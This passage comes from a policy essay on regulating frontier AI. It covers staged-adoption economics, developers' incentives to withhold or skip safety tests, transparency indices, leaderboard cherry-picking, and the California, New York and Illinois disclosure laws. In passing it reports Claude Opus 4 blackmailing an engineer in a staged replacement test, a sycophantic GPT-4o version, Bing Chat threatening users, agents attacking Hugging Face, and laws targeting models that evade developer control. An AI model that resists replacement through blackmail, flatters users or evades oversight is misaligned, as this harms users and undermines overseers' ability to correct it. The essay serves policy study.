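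Defenders of the strong principle can reply that the dangers are not equal, because society can recover from a delayed treatment but not from extinction. This is reasonable, but it requires comparing the size and probability of the losses on each side, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary. In the worked example, precaution amounts to giving a catastrophe extra weight. A government that treated a loss of 80 as more than 100 would prefer the strict rule to doing nothing.

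### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists have built several models of AI regulation under uncertainty, and the conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions about how society learns. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns simply as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster strikes at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

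Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen, so the best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the others later. In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors that adopt the technology cannot give it up. Full adoption should then take about 40 years.

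In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that grows faster should be adopted more slowly. If it grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the best adoption path takes almost 60 years. This result holds because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and that a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long future it protects. If the harms are smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

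The figures are illustrative and are not recommendations. The 20% is roughly double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. The model also assumes that growth stays below the discount rate, set at 4% in the example, so it excludes the most dramatic forecasts of AI-driven growth.

Gans objects to the assumption that learning takes only time. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, had noted the same assumption in Arrow and Fisher's work, where information about the land arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. With AI, some harms may be discovered only when many people use it. Gans calls learning from such use "learning by doing" and contrasts it with "lab learning", which needs no public use. The table gives his results for how the chance to learn should change the initial pace of adoption.

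| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower if AI looks beneficial on average; possibly faster if it looks harmful |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if AI looks beneficial on average; no change if it looks harmful |

For example, suppose that using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 5. A government that has no chance to learn whether AI is harmful should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If the government can learn this from the first period and stop using AI before a second, equally important one, it should accept a probability of up to about 33%, because the first period also provides information.

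This argument works for AI tutors, for example, because their effect on students' motivation may not show up in a laboratory, but it fails for biological weapons, because the experiment could kill people before anyone learned from it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning and recommends an adjustable cap on how quickly a technology may scale up. This cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, however companies learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) focuses on uncertainty about how productive safety research is. This uncertainty matters for any proposed pause, because society may learn very little from a delay unless researchers use the time well.

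### Why a tax on expected harm can fail

The standard economic remedy for harm to other people is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes tailored to each sector can produce exactly the right pace of adoption. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a different conclusion because in its model the developer and the regulator disagree about the danger, and the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs.

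The model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release an AI system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to produce information, though each extra user raises that likelihood by less than the one before. In the second period, everyone sees the results, and the developer either releases the system widely or withdraws it. The developer earns the revenue but bears little or none of the harm to others, so without regulation it releases too much in both periods.

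A tax on actual damage, similar to legal liability, solves this only if the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs. In the worked example, a developer who sees a 1% chance of a loss of 80 expects to pay 0.8, while the regulator expects damage of 8. The developer may therefore go ahead with a release that the regulator would have refused.

Charging the tax in advance, based on the harm the regulator expects, solves most of that problem but leaves another. One reason to release a system to a few people is to find out whether a wider release would be safe. An optimistic developer expects good news, so it expects more future profit from the test than the regulator thinks is justified, and it tests on too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimists more than pessimists. But it cannot tell who is an optimist, and if it asked, developers would pretend to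 be pessimists to lower their tax. A single tax rate would leave some developers testing on too many people and others on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues replace the tax with a limit on the number of users. In the first stage, the regulator allows a full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise, it permits a test and caps the number of users at the point where the information from one more user is just worth the added harm. In the second stage, it uses the test results to decide whether to approve a wide release or order a withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what developers believe, because they would all like to exceed the cap and so will all stop at it.

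Something like this already exists. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies try out products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026, although in that case the developer, rather than a regulator, chose to limit access.

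Their case against taxes applies only to a tax with a constant rate per user. They acknowledge that a tax would work as well as the cap if it confiscated a developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the right number of users, but such a tax is hard to distinguish from a ban.

A bigger weakness of these models is that every outcome is evaluated using the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy will keep useful products off the market and still count as a success in the model. The regulator also has to estimate the benefits, the harm and how much it would learn from a test, which most governments would find difficult.

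The model also assumes that test results are public. Guerreiro and colleagues say they are studying honest disagreement about a risk neither side understands, not a developer that hides what it knows. They think liability can work well when developers are much better informed and disagreement is small, as long as someone can measure the damage, trace it to the developer and make the developer pay. Frontier developers may be both better informed and more optimistic than regulators, so a limited release would need a way to ensure that its results become public.

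### Where the models break

All of these calculations require a probability of an AI catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable one. In the worked example, the imperfect test is worth nothing if the initial probability is 3% and about 4.1 if it is 12%, and informed people disagree by far more than that. The OECD argues that waiting can still make sense when the probabilities are unknown, because new information may reveal them. It can also help to ask only whether the probability is above the break-even point of 12.5%. A legislator who cannot choose between 2% and 10% may still be confident that it is lower, which is enough to reject the strict rule for now but not to estimate the test's value.

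People also disagree about what to count as harm, and tests cannot settle that. Someone who fears that a licensing scheme would leave AI in the hands of a few companies might put the cost of the rule at 30 instead of 10, which raises the break-even probability to 37.5%. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage to democracy in the same units as lost economic output. A model needs a common unit, but how much lost output should count as equal to a given amount of damage to democracy is a political judgement.

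Limited release is less useful when the test itself is dangerous. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm to others rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small test can do only a little damage. This is plausible for a chatbot that spreads misinformation, but if a model can help someone make a virus, a single user might be enough to cause a disaster. In the worked example, a chance of about 4% that the test would itself cause the loss of 80 would cancel the test's value. If a release cannot be reversed, the two-stage policy becomes a single decision to allow or forbid it, based on the evidence already available.

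A cap on users also can't prevent a system from causing harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. To learn about such systems safely, a government would have to regulate test conditions, including how the developer contains the model, before anyone knew how dangerous the model was.

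## How developers' private knowledge distorts the evidence

A government that wanted to regulate how a developer tests a new model would need to know what the model can do, how the developer contains it and what went wrong with the previous model. Usually only the developer knows these things. Developers also choose what to test, record and publish, and they have reasons to choose differently when the results are bad. The published evidence is therefore likely to be biased as well as incomplete, which is a worse problem than if the facts were missing at random.

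### What developers know and others do not

The private knowledge is roughly of five kinds.

- Unreleased models. Most documentation comes out with a release, so a model that the developer uses only internally may have none.
- Full test results. With a major release, developers usually publish a model report, often called a system card, on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. They decide which scores go in. They also know about the tests they abandoned and how earlier versions did.
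- Training. The developer knows what data and how much computing power went into a model, and what it cost.
- Usage. Company logs show what people ask for, how often the model refuses and how often users get around the refusal.
- Near misses. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI web-browsing assistant, threatened some of its users. It could not hurt anyone, but Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the fault without ever publishing a report on the technical and management decisions behind it.

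The most thorough attempt to measure this gap is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that began in 2023 ("foundation model" is roughly another name for a general-purpose model). The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power the final training run used. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves; seven did, and the researchers gathered public information on six others. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which raised them by about 10 points on average.

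The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

| What the developer knows | What the 13 companies told the public in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Where the training data came from | 31% of the available points; only IBM named its licensed sources |
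| What the training data contains | 15%; eight companies disclosed nothing |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26%; only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, said how much computing the final training run took |
| Risks | 32%; four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model |
| Safeguards | 37%; three companies published evidence of how well theirs work |
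| Usage | 25%; no company gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model |
| Unreleased models | Not scored |

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published tests of their models' risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help to sell a product, while risk findings may invite lawsuits. None of the companies disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorization rather than ability.

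The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and part of the fall in 2025 comes from a change in scoring. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter, so a company no longer earns a point for announcing that its model is capable of "text generation". But some of the fall reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs published its computing power and carbon emissions in 2024 and stopped in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to report on themselves fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the project. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and last and second to last in 2025.

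The total score is a poor guide to what outsiders know about severe risks, because every question counts equally, whether it is about water use or risk tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for training resources but 60% of the points for risks. Google and Meta earned 20% of the risk points, and xAI earned none. The index also records only whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true, and it covers only models already on the market.

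Wan and colleagues take the wide spread of scores as a sign that secrecy is mostly a choice. IBM shows that a company can answer almost every question on the list and stay in business. But IBM says its model cost about $10 million to build, a small fraction of what a leading model costs, so its rivals had less to learn from the answers.

### Why silence does not give a developer away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that this kind of secrecy should not work. Suppose every developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and can either publish the truth or say nothing. If nobody published, customers and regulators would assume that each model was average, at 0.5. A developer at 0.8 would be underrated, so it would publish, as would every other developer above 0.5. The silent developers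 would then lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only the least safe developer is silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and if it worked for AI, there would be little need for a disclosure law.

Developers can be expected to volunteer even unfavorable information only if publishing costs them nothing, the audience notices their silence, and the audience knows they have something to publish. The first condition clearly fails for training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a developer that lists its sources may help future plaintiffs.

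The third condition is the least likely to hold for risk tests. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that company managers can withhold bad news when investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has no news. Suppose a share *p* of AI developers have tested their models and the rest have not. Developers without results have to stay silent, so if a developer with a bad result also stays silent, outsiders will assume it has not tested.

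Say that developers with a result below some threshold *t* keep it to themselves. The silent group then has two parts. The untested models are a share 1 − *p* of the total and have an average safety of 0.5. The hidden failures are a share *pt* and have an average safety of *t*/2. Outsiders can only judge the group as a whole, so they estimate the safety of a silent developer's model at

[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

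A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well with either choice, so this estimate must equal *t*. Solving gives *t* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)). If half of developers have run the test, the threshold is 0.707 ÷ 1.707, or 0.41.

| Developers who have run the test | They stay silent below | Share of all developers hiding a result | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
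| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | none are silent |

The outsiders in this model know that some developers are hiding something, and their estimate is right on average but wrong about almost every individual developer. When half of developers are tested, outsiders rate an AI model at 0.1 as if it were at 0.41, and they underrate a typical untested AI model, which is at 0.5.

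More testing also does not necessarily mean fewer hidden results. When the share of developers that have tested their models rises from 50% to 90%, each developer becomes less willing to hide a result, but more developers have one to hide, so the number of hidden results stays about the same. A government could do much to reduce hiding without seeing any results, by finding out which developers ran the test. Once outsiders know that a developer has tested its model, it can no longer pass for one that has not, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies to it again.

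### Choosing the best of many tests

Knowing that a developer ran a test is less useful if the developer ran thirty versions and published one. The best-documented example of such selective publication in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking run by LMArena. A visitor types in a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores.

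Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions, and that only the released version's score appeared in the ranking. They counted the private versions tested from January to March 2025 and found 27 from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

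Picking the best of several scores exaggerates a model's performance, because every score is partly luck. To see by how much, the researchers entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Their simulation is harder to rely on, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten private versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

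In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation rests on an arbitrary guess about how much versions differ. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects the gain to vanish as new votes arrive. It adds that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap, and that its policy on private tests has been public since March 2024 and is open to any company. Cohere, the AI company where most of the paper's authors work, had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

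Some of this is fair, but the overlapping margins of error are what let a company gain by picking its best score. With a margin of about 20 points either way, as in the Cohere experiment, the best of 27 identical models would on average score roughly 20 points too high by luck alone. More votes shrink the margin, which probably explains most of the difference between the two sides' figures. When a company has tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena now promises to mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in.

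That still leaves the other scores private. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena didn't address this in its first public reply. He thought the unpublished scores would help people judge how good each company is at building useful models, since one good model out of 27 attempts is less impressive than one out of two.

Chatbot Arena measures what users like, and nothing in the study suggests that Meta or any other developer picked among safety results. Doing so would bias the reported results in the same way. The researchers could count Meta's versions only because the contests took place on a public website, and no outsider has a similar record of the safety tests that developers run internally.

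### What developers' documents leave out

Researchers can at least study what developers publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored each for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of workers who label data. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand what the evaluators had done. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

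The study's design probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers searched for outside studies subject by subject, so the ones they found nearly always had something to report, but they marked developers down for every subject a report skipped. The trend within each company is more informative. Meta described its tests for bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers knew how to measure these things, because they had done it before.

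Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit groups that build models. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad. Another said evaluations tend to happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews is a small sample, and some gaps had more ordinary causes, such as the lack of a good method for measuring privacy risks. The study also left out biological weapons and other severe risks, on which the largest developers publish more.

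*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes model cards for downloadable models whose safety sections warn of "harmful content" without explaining how developers tested for it or what failures they found. The most popular models are no better documented than the rest. This is a problem for the unravelling argument, which relies on customers to penalize developers that withhold information.

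Developers can also be selective in disclosing changes to their own safety commitments. Most large developers publish a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, and revise it from time to time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared each change with the developer's own summary of what was new. In 64% of the cases where a commitment changed materially, the summary did not identify both the commitment and the direction of the change. Counting vague mentions as disclosure lowers the figure to 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to announce 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened one.

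An employee who writes a summary in a hurry will miss things, but has no obvious reason to miss bad news more often than good. The coding is a weak point, since an AI system did the first pass and only Zhu checked it by hand. In any case, developers could easily let readers see every change by publishing a marked-up copy with each revision. Anthropic has done this for its main framework since version 2.2, while xAI has published no account of its revisions.

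### Disputes over unpublished research

Employees sometimes say that a company held back research it had already done. In 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about harm to the economy, such as which jobs AI might replace. The story, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, relied on four anonymous sources and said a dispute over this had contributed to at least two employees leaving. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left that September. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between real research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that he now works at METR,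 a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope.

Google had a similar dispute in December 2020, when managers told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics research, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication. The paper came out the following year and became one of the most cited in the field.

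Outsiders struggle to settle such cases, because companies do turn down weak papers and researchers do overrate their own. Anyone could read Gebru's paper and form an opinion, but if OpenAI has an unpublished economic study, nobody outside the company can assess it. Drug companies long kept unfavourable trials to themselves, and outsiders could see what was missing only when trials were listed in public registers.

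### Strategic ignorance

Forcing developers to publish whatever they find can backfire, because a company that has to publish its test results may prefer not to test. Suppose a developer can sell an untested model for 50, and a test is equally likely to raise the price to 60 or lower it to 20. Assume for simplicity that outsiders treat any silent developer as untested. If the developer may hide a bad result, it will sell at 60 or 50 with equal probability, for an average of 55, so a test that costs less than 5 is worth running. If it must publish, the average falls to 40, and it does better to skip the test and sell at 50.

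In 1985, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite worked out a fuller version of this argument for a seller who can test a product secretly and at no cost. If the seller has no duty to disclose, buyers won't believe that the seller is ignorant. They assume that silence means bad results, so the seller tests and publishes. If the seller must disclose what it knows, buyers can believe that a law-abiding seller who publishes nothing has no results, so the seller may decide not to test.

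This result seems to contradict Dye's because the two models differ in one assumption. In Dye's model, chance decides who has a result, so those who stay silent often have nothing to disclose. Matthews and Postlewaite assume that the seller can get a result for free, so without the law there is no innocent explanation for silence. Frontier AI is probably closer to Dye's model for expensive tests, such as trials of whether an AI model helps novices in a laboratory, and closer to Matthews and Postlewaite's for a standard set of questions that takes an afternoon.

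In 1994, Steven Shavell added the cost of investigating to the analysis of disclosure. He agreed that a duty to disclose makes sellers investigate less, but he did not think this was a good reason to drop the duty, because sellers who can hide bad news investigate too much in the hope of finding good news to advertise. This reasoning fits ordinary sales better than frontier AI, where much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything. Developers therefore already have too little reason to look for dangers, and a rule that discourages looking makes this worse.

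A law could fix this by requiring the test as well as the disclosure. In the example, the public would then get the result, but the developer would earn 40 on average instead of 50, so it might oppose such a law. A duty to disclose without a duty to test can be worse than no duty at all, because the developer may skip the test, and then nobody learns about the fault. A developer that runs the test and hides a bad result at least knows about the fault and may fix it.

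Liability law gives companies another reason not to investigate the dangers of their products. A company that harms someone by accident may owe compensation, but one that knew of the danger and sold the product anyway may also owe punitive damages. The proof that it knew often comes from its own files, so lawyers advise employees to be careful about what they write down.

The case that made this advice famous concerned the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. In 1972 a Pinto caught fire in California after being hit this way. The driver died, and Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger, was badly burned. At the trial, Grimshaw's lawyers used Ford's own crash tests, which had revealed the weakness, and its estimates of how little a repair would cost per car. In 1978 the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut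 to $3.5 million.

Most people remember a different document, in which Ford weighed an $11 repair against $200,000 for each life lost. The law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that Ford had written it for the federal safety regulator, that it concerned fires after rollovers in all makes of car, and that the figure for a life came from the regulator. The judge kept the document out of the trial. So the analysis that most damaged Ford's reputation was the kind a regulator would want a company to do, which gives other companies little encouragement to do the same.

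Some evidence suggests that technology companies have learned this lesson. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, and criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. In September 2025 current and former Meta researchers told Congress that company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022.

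Neither case involved frontier models, and it is hard to know whether AI developers avoid tests for legal reasons, because a test that nobody ran leaves no document. One of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed described the opposite motive, saying that companies run evaluations to decide how much risk to accept. A developer that expects to be in business for years has good reasons to find out what its models do, but it might still prefer not to have the findings in writing. Casper and colleagues want to make documentation compulsory partly because a developer that has to record a danger, and knows a court may read the record, has more reason to deal with it.

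### Who produces the outside evidence

Independent researchers could fill some of these gaps, but many have ties to the same companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the academic computer scientists it examined had at some point worked for or received funding from a big technology company.

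Casper and colleagues also name the five academics whose company ties were not listed in the 2024 article on evidence-based policy. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four had co-founded AI or data companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl). In October 2024 the article was updated with a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", but the note did not list them.

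The group disclosed much more in its 2025 article. The acknowledgements listed company ties for eight of the twenty authors, including a part-time job at Meta, consulting for the chipmaker Nvidia, a seat on the board of Inflection AI, and Li's, Liang's and Stoica's companies. The group did not mention Varoquaux's, though it noted that several authors had other affiliations. Pineau had left Meta by then.

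It would be a mistake to read too much into the ties themselves. The article with the longer list of declared interests also called on governments to make companies disclose more, which an industry front would be unlikely to do. Readers need to know about a tie so that they can check the argument more carefully, which they could not do in 2024.

The same applies to the research on secrecy. Singh and colleagues disclose that they compete with the companies they criticise. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. Some of Reuel's co-authors had worked on models in the study. Zhu's AI coder was a Claude model made by Anthropic, one of the companies under examination. On the other side, a few philanthropic funders who worry about catastrophe pay for a good deal of AI safety research. Perhaps everyone who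 knows frontier AI well has some connection to someone with a stake in it.

### Why developers sometimes publish bad news

Developers sometimes publish unfavorable evidence about their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a staged test in which its Claude Opus 4 model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. That spring OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then published an account of what had gone wrong. OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had released the model anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to publish these findings, and Microsoft never published a comparable account of Bing Chat.

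OpenAI and Anthropic had several possible reasons to publish these findings. Millions of people had already noticed the flattery, so OpenAI had little left to hide and could at least give its own account. Researchers like to publish, and a company that forbids it will find them harder to hire. A warning also helps other developers look for the same fault. Less noble reasons are that a frightening result is publicity for a powerful model, and that a reputation for candour may give a developer more influence over the rules. Unravelling may also play a part, since both companies sell to businesses and governments that read model reports and might ask why a chapter was missing.

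Both disclosures were fairly easy to make, however, because the blackmail happened only in a staged test and OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering model. A developer would have much more to lose by announcing that it was selling a dangerous model it did not know how to fix. Developers also share some information only with selected readers. Anthropic, for example, has shown outside reviewers passages that it removed from the public versions of its risk reports.

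Outside pressure seems to work up to a point. A review of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft found that 11 had published nothing about that protection by the end of 2024. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index had described their precautions, some because they were asked to for the index. But Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and all five were in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that large developers want to avoid a conspicuously low score but see little to gain from a high one.

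## Laws that require developers to publish safety information

Until recently, American developers could choose whether to publish a safety framework or a model report, and could stop at any time. That changed on 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union also expects developers to write these documents, but most of the detail goes to officials instead of the public.

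### From the California report to SB 53

The governor's working group published the California report in June 2025, nine months after the veto of SB 1047. According to Swift (2025), *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*, the report set out eight principles and found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development. To remedy this, it recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers have much of the technical expertise, so under this approach they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check their claims.

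Three weeks after the report came out, Wiener rebuilt a smaller bill of his, SB 53, around these ideas. The press release, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group and its approach. The bill then shrank on its way through the legislature. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists changes meant to satisfy opponents. Among them:

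- The bill lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue above which a developer has the full set of duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of the models they use internally, only to send the state confidential summaries.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department will advise the legislature on this every year instead.

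*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill in September 2025, while Anthropic supported it. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

The changes weakened the provisions for verifying companies' claims more than those that rely on trusting the companies. Audits would have brought an outsider into each large company to check its claims. Without them, the state relies mainly on a ban on misleading statements, the threat of a lawsuit and employees who report problems. These mostly help once somebody suspects that something is wrong.

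### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

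The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes discrimination and misinformation, so Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 ignored them applies here too.

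The definition includes a test of marginal risk. It excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. If other models counted as sources, a developer could excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives it too.

A large developer's first duty is to publish a safety framework on ten topics. It must explain, among other things, how it decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This should make it harder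 for developers to weaken commitments quietly, which Zhu found they often did. However, the law does not require them to publish a copy with the changes marked, and the developer initially decides which changes are material.

The second duty is to publish a model report, which the law calls a transparency report, at or before each release. Every frontier developer must give seven basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. The law therefore adds little work for a company that already publishes thorough system cards, but it prevents the company from stopping publication.

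Developers do not have to publish a model report for an unreleased model. A large developer must, however, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries. Because the requirement covers "any assessment," a developer that assessed nothing in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to send.

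SB 53 only partly prevents strategic ignorance, because developers must run the tests promised in their frameworks but write those frameworks themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they address catastrophic risks. The explanation is still useful, because a developer that says it has assessed its model can no longer claim that it never did.

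Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose information about training data, because another California law already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about it.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to file a required incident report or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. Even for the smallest company in this group, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that skipped its model report would break the law but could not be fined under it.

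### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", but she had already agreed changes with the legislature. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

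Small differences in wording between the California and New York laws could matter. California asks how a developer "approaches" each topic in its framework, while the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer also needs New York's agreement to report on internal use less often than quarterly. The larger difference is New York's new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, described in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Developers fund the office through fees, and it can issue rules, so New York may be able to demand better frameworks without passing another law.

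Illinois went further and restored the audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The state is also entitled to only a redacted copy, even though the law is meant to help officials verify what companies say.

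NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditor checks whether a company meets its own standards. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every year. New York included a similar audit clause in its original bill but dropped it during negotiations that, according to the same article, industry heavily influenced.

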